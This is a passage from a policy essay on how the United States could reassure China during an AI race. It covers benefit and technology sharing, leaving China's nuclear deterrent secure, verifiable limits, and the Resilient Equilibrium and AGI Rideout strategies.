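The requirements are much lower if the rival is unsure what AI can do. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that overwhelming power is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it first. The chance that Washington gets such power is then 30 per cent. The rival attacks only if it puts the overall chance of subjugation above 20 per cent, so it waits unless it is more than about 67 per cent sure that Washington would use the power against it. If it were certain that Washington would get the power, it would attack once it was more than 20 per cent sure of this.

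Some of the weaker signals may therefore be useful together. A vow, a law and a set of published rules cannot convince a frightened government that it is completely safe, but they might lower its estimate of the danger from 80 per cent to 60.

The rival also has less to fear if the leader's advantage would be temporary. If the rival expected to catch up after a few years, so that its loss from subjugation would be 40 instead of 100, it would tolerate a 50 per cent chance of being subjugated. The promise would have to hold only until the rival caught up. An aggressive leader would also gain less from a temporary advantage, so a smaller penalty would restrain it.

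Such doubts are probably common in Beijing, as Delaney suggests. Signals of restraint are therefore most likely to work now, although China's government has little reason to demand them yet, and may fail during an intelligence explosion, when it would want them most.

### Sharing benefits now and later

The leader can also make waiting more attractive by sharing some of the gains with its rival. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes efforts to widen access to AI's economic and social benefits, and mentions making that access conditional on common safety rules. Mueller similarly thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Tan's proposal to share the prize between the two racers rests on the same idea.

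Rewards that the leader can withdraw do little to solve the commitment problem. In the example from earlier sections, where war destroys a fifth of the prize and the trailing power's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.4 to zero, even giving the trailing power all of this year's benefit would not prevent an attack. Also giving it something the leader could never take back, worth about a quarter of the benefit in every later year, would be enough. So the rewards that would best reassure China are ones Washington could not use to keep it cooperative, because Washington could not stop them.

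The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, in which the United States would give other states technology, military capabilities or some control over its most advanced models. Power-sharing might win agreements that money could not, such as a Chinese promise to stop developing extremely advanced AI. If rivals could get the security benefits of AI without building it, the American project would also face less pressure to cut corners on safety. But sharing power with China would strengthen the country that Washington regards as its main military competitor, and American politicians would probably resist this more than any payment.

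Technology has an advantage over money as an incentive, because a country cannot be made to forget a technique it has learned. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The bargain is self-enforcing because the trailing state can start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so it can work even when nobody would believe a promise of payment.

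Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a state far behind cannot threaten to resume a race it would certainly lose, while a state close behind could use what it learned to overtake the leader. A leader that waits for its lead to grow may therefore wait until the bargain no longer works. If the American lead grew from seven months to several years, China's threat to race again would have little credibility, and Washington would have less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

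An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, proposes going further and sharing each new frontier model with China. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and one country's use of it does not reduce another's. But by sharing its models the leader would give up its lead, and with it the better terms it hoped to gain by waiting. Washington could also stop sharing just before the most important model, though Beijing would then be only one model behind, which is better than its position now.

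### The rival's nuclear deterrent

A leader could reassure its rival about survival without sharing anything, by leaving the rival's nuclear weapons secure. If China were sure that it could always retaliate, losing the AI race would reduce its influence and income but not end its independence. If a secure arsenal cut China's loss in the last example from 100 to 25, China would wait even if it put the chance of American aggression at 80 per cent.

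The United States has done something similar before. Patell and Guest note that at times during the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that strictly limited missile defences, to keep each side vulnerable to the other. But a later president, who saw the world differently, withdrew from the treaty in 2002. A promise today not to use AI to track submarines or build a perfect missile shield could end the same way, and China would have to detect the change in time to respond.

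Research on finding submarines is also much harder to observe than missile interceptors. China may therefore trust its own precautions, which it has the means to take, more than an American promise. Washington could help mainly by not treating a larger or better hidden Chinese arsenal as a sign of aggression. A first step might build on the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest in scope but a possible foundation for talks on mutual restraint.

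### Limits that inspectors can check

The two powers could also agree to limit AI development and let inspectors check that they comply. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, think this is nearly impossible because AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and both are spread across the whole economy. An inspector would need to see algorithms, training data and how the owner uses its systems, and could learn military and commercial secrets from all three.

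Nuclear inspections are easier than AI inspections because nuclear work happens at a few special sites. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who examined a leading AI model could learn how to build a better one. A thorough inspection might therefore reduce the lead that the agreement was supposed to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might run military AI on separate networks and hardware, or add technical markers. Vaynman and Volpe cite rockets, which were once deployed the same way whether they carried warheads or satellites. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so the two were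 easy to tell apart.

Marking AI weapons would help with weapons more than with the fear of a permanent loss. A mark can identify an AI-guided missile, but a trailing power worries most about a general model working on its own successor in a commercial data centre. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so their plan suits near-equals better than a leader whose advantage is growing.

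A narrower limit might be less intrusive to verify. Inspectors could count chips, for example, without reading the code that runs on them or learning how a lab trains its models. But a limit on compute would not cover improvements in algorithms, which could let a lab do much more with the same chips.

### Resilience and riding out

Mazarr proposes a plan called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence about Chinese AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare American society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. This preparation, the most important part of the plan, includes dispersing and protecting AI facilities, strengthening computer security, and practising how to run essential services when parts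 of them fail.

Mazarr takes the Cold War as his model. He thinks peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, rather than on threats to strike first. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

A promise not to attack China's AI programme would address one real fear, that a leader with a monopoly on AGI would strike to keep it, but not the fear of what the leader might do with its AI afterwards. That second fear may matter little if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, since China would have years to adapt. If progress is sudden, better American defences would reassure Americans far more than China.

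Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy, AGI Rideout, which aims to avoid disaster during the race rather than to win or slow it. The strategy calls for making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. In a RAND podcast, Mueller compared the race to taking a boat through rapids, where nobody controls the current and much of the task is staying afloat.

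The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it without having to respond at once. In the 1950s the superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s their arsenals could survive one, and crises became less tense because leaders had time to think. Frelinger describes time as an asset for this reason.

The late 1960s were calm because both sides had forces that could survive an attack. A Rideout strategy that protected only the United States would make Washington more patient but leave Beijing as anxious as before. To give China a reason to wait, the United States would also have to accept a China that could ride out an attack. Mueller notes that Washington cannot both protect its data centres fully and leave them exposed to reassure China, and that sharing technology makes a rival better able to attack. Measures such as backup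 power and duplicate facilities have the advantage of threatening nobody.

### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint serves the United States, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if America won. Many Americans would object that a country with a winning position should not limit itself to please an adversary, but Patell and Guest answer that restraint gives up only the ability to destroy another state's independence and leaves Washington free to compete in everything else.

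How much the United States would give up depends on how likely it is to gain that ability. Suppose that overwhelming power would be worth 50 to it and that a war would mean a loss of 20. If it has a 2 per cent chance of ever obtaining such power, the option is worth 1, and giving it up is worthwhile if this lowers the risk of war by more than five percentage points. If the chance were 20 per cent, the risk of war would have to fall by more than 50 points. The evidence that a well-defended nuclear power would keep its deterrent suggests that the chance is closer to 2 per cent, so Washington would be giving up little.

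The objection is stronger when the rival starts to ask for more. If the Chinese government found that expressing alarm won it concessions, it might exaggerate its fears and demand that the United States withdraw from Asia in return for staying calm. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and want the commitments to cover little beyond sovereignty. Taiwan makes that limit hard to keep. A promise might not reassure Beijing unless it barred the United States from defending the island, and that would mean abandoning a partner for the sake of peace.

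In 2026 Washington is mostly sending the opposite signals. Quaranto, who writes on peacebuilding, quotes Hegseth's January strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments notice whatever fits their suspicions. If a president began to show restraint only when American AI was about to pull away, Beijing would have little reason to believe it, because an aggressive president would do the same.
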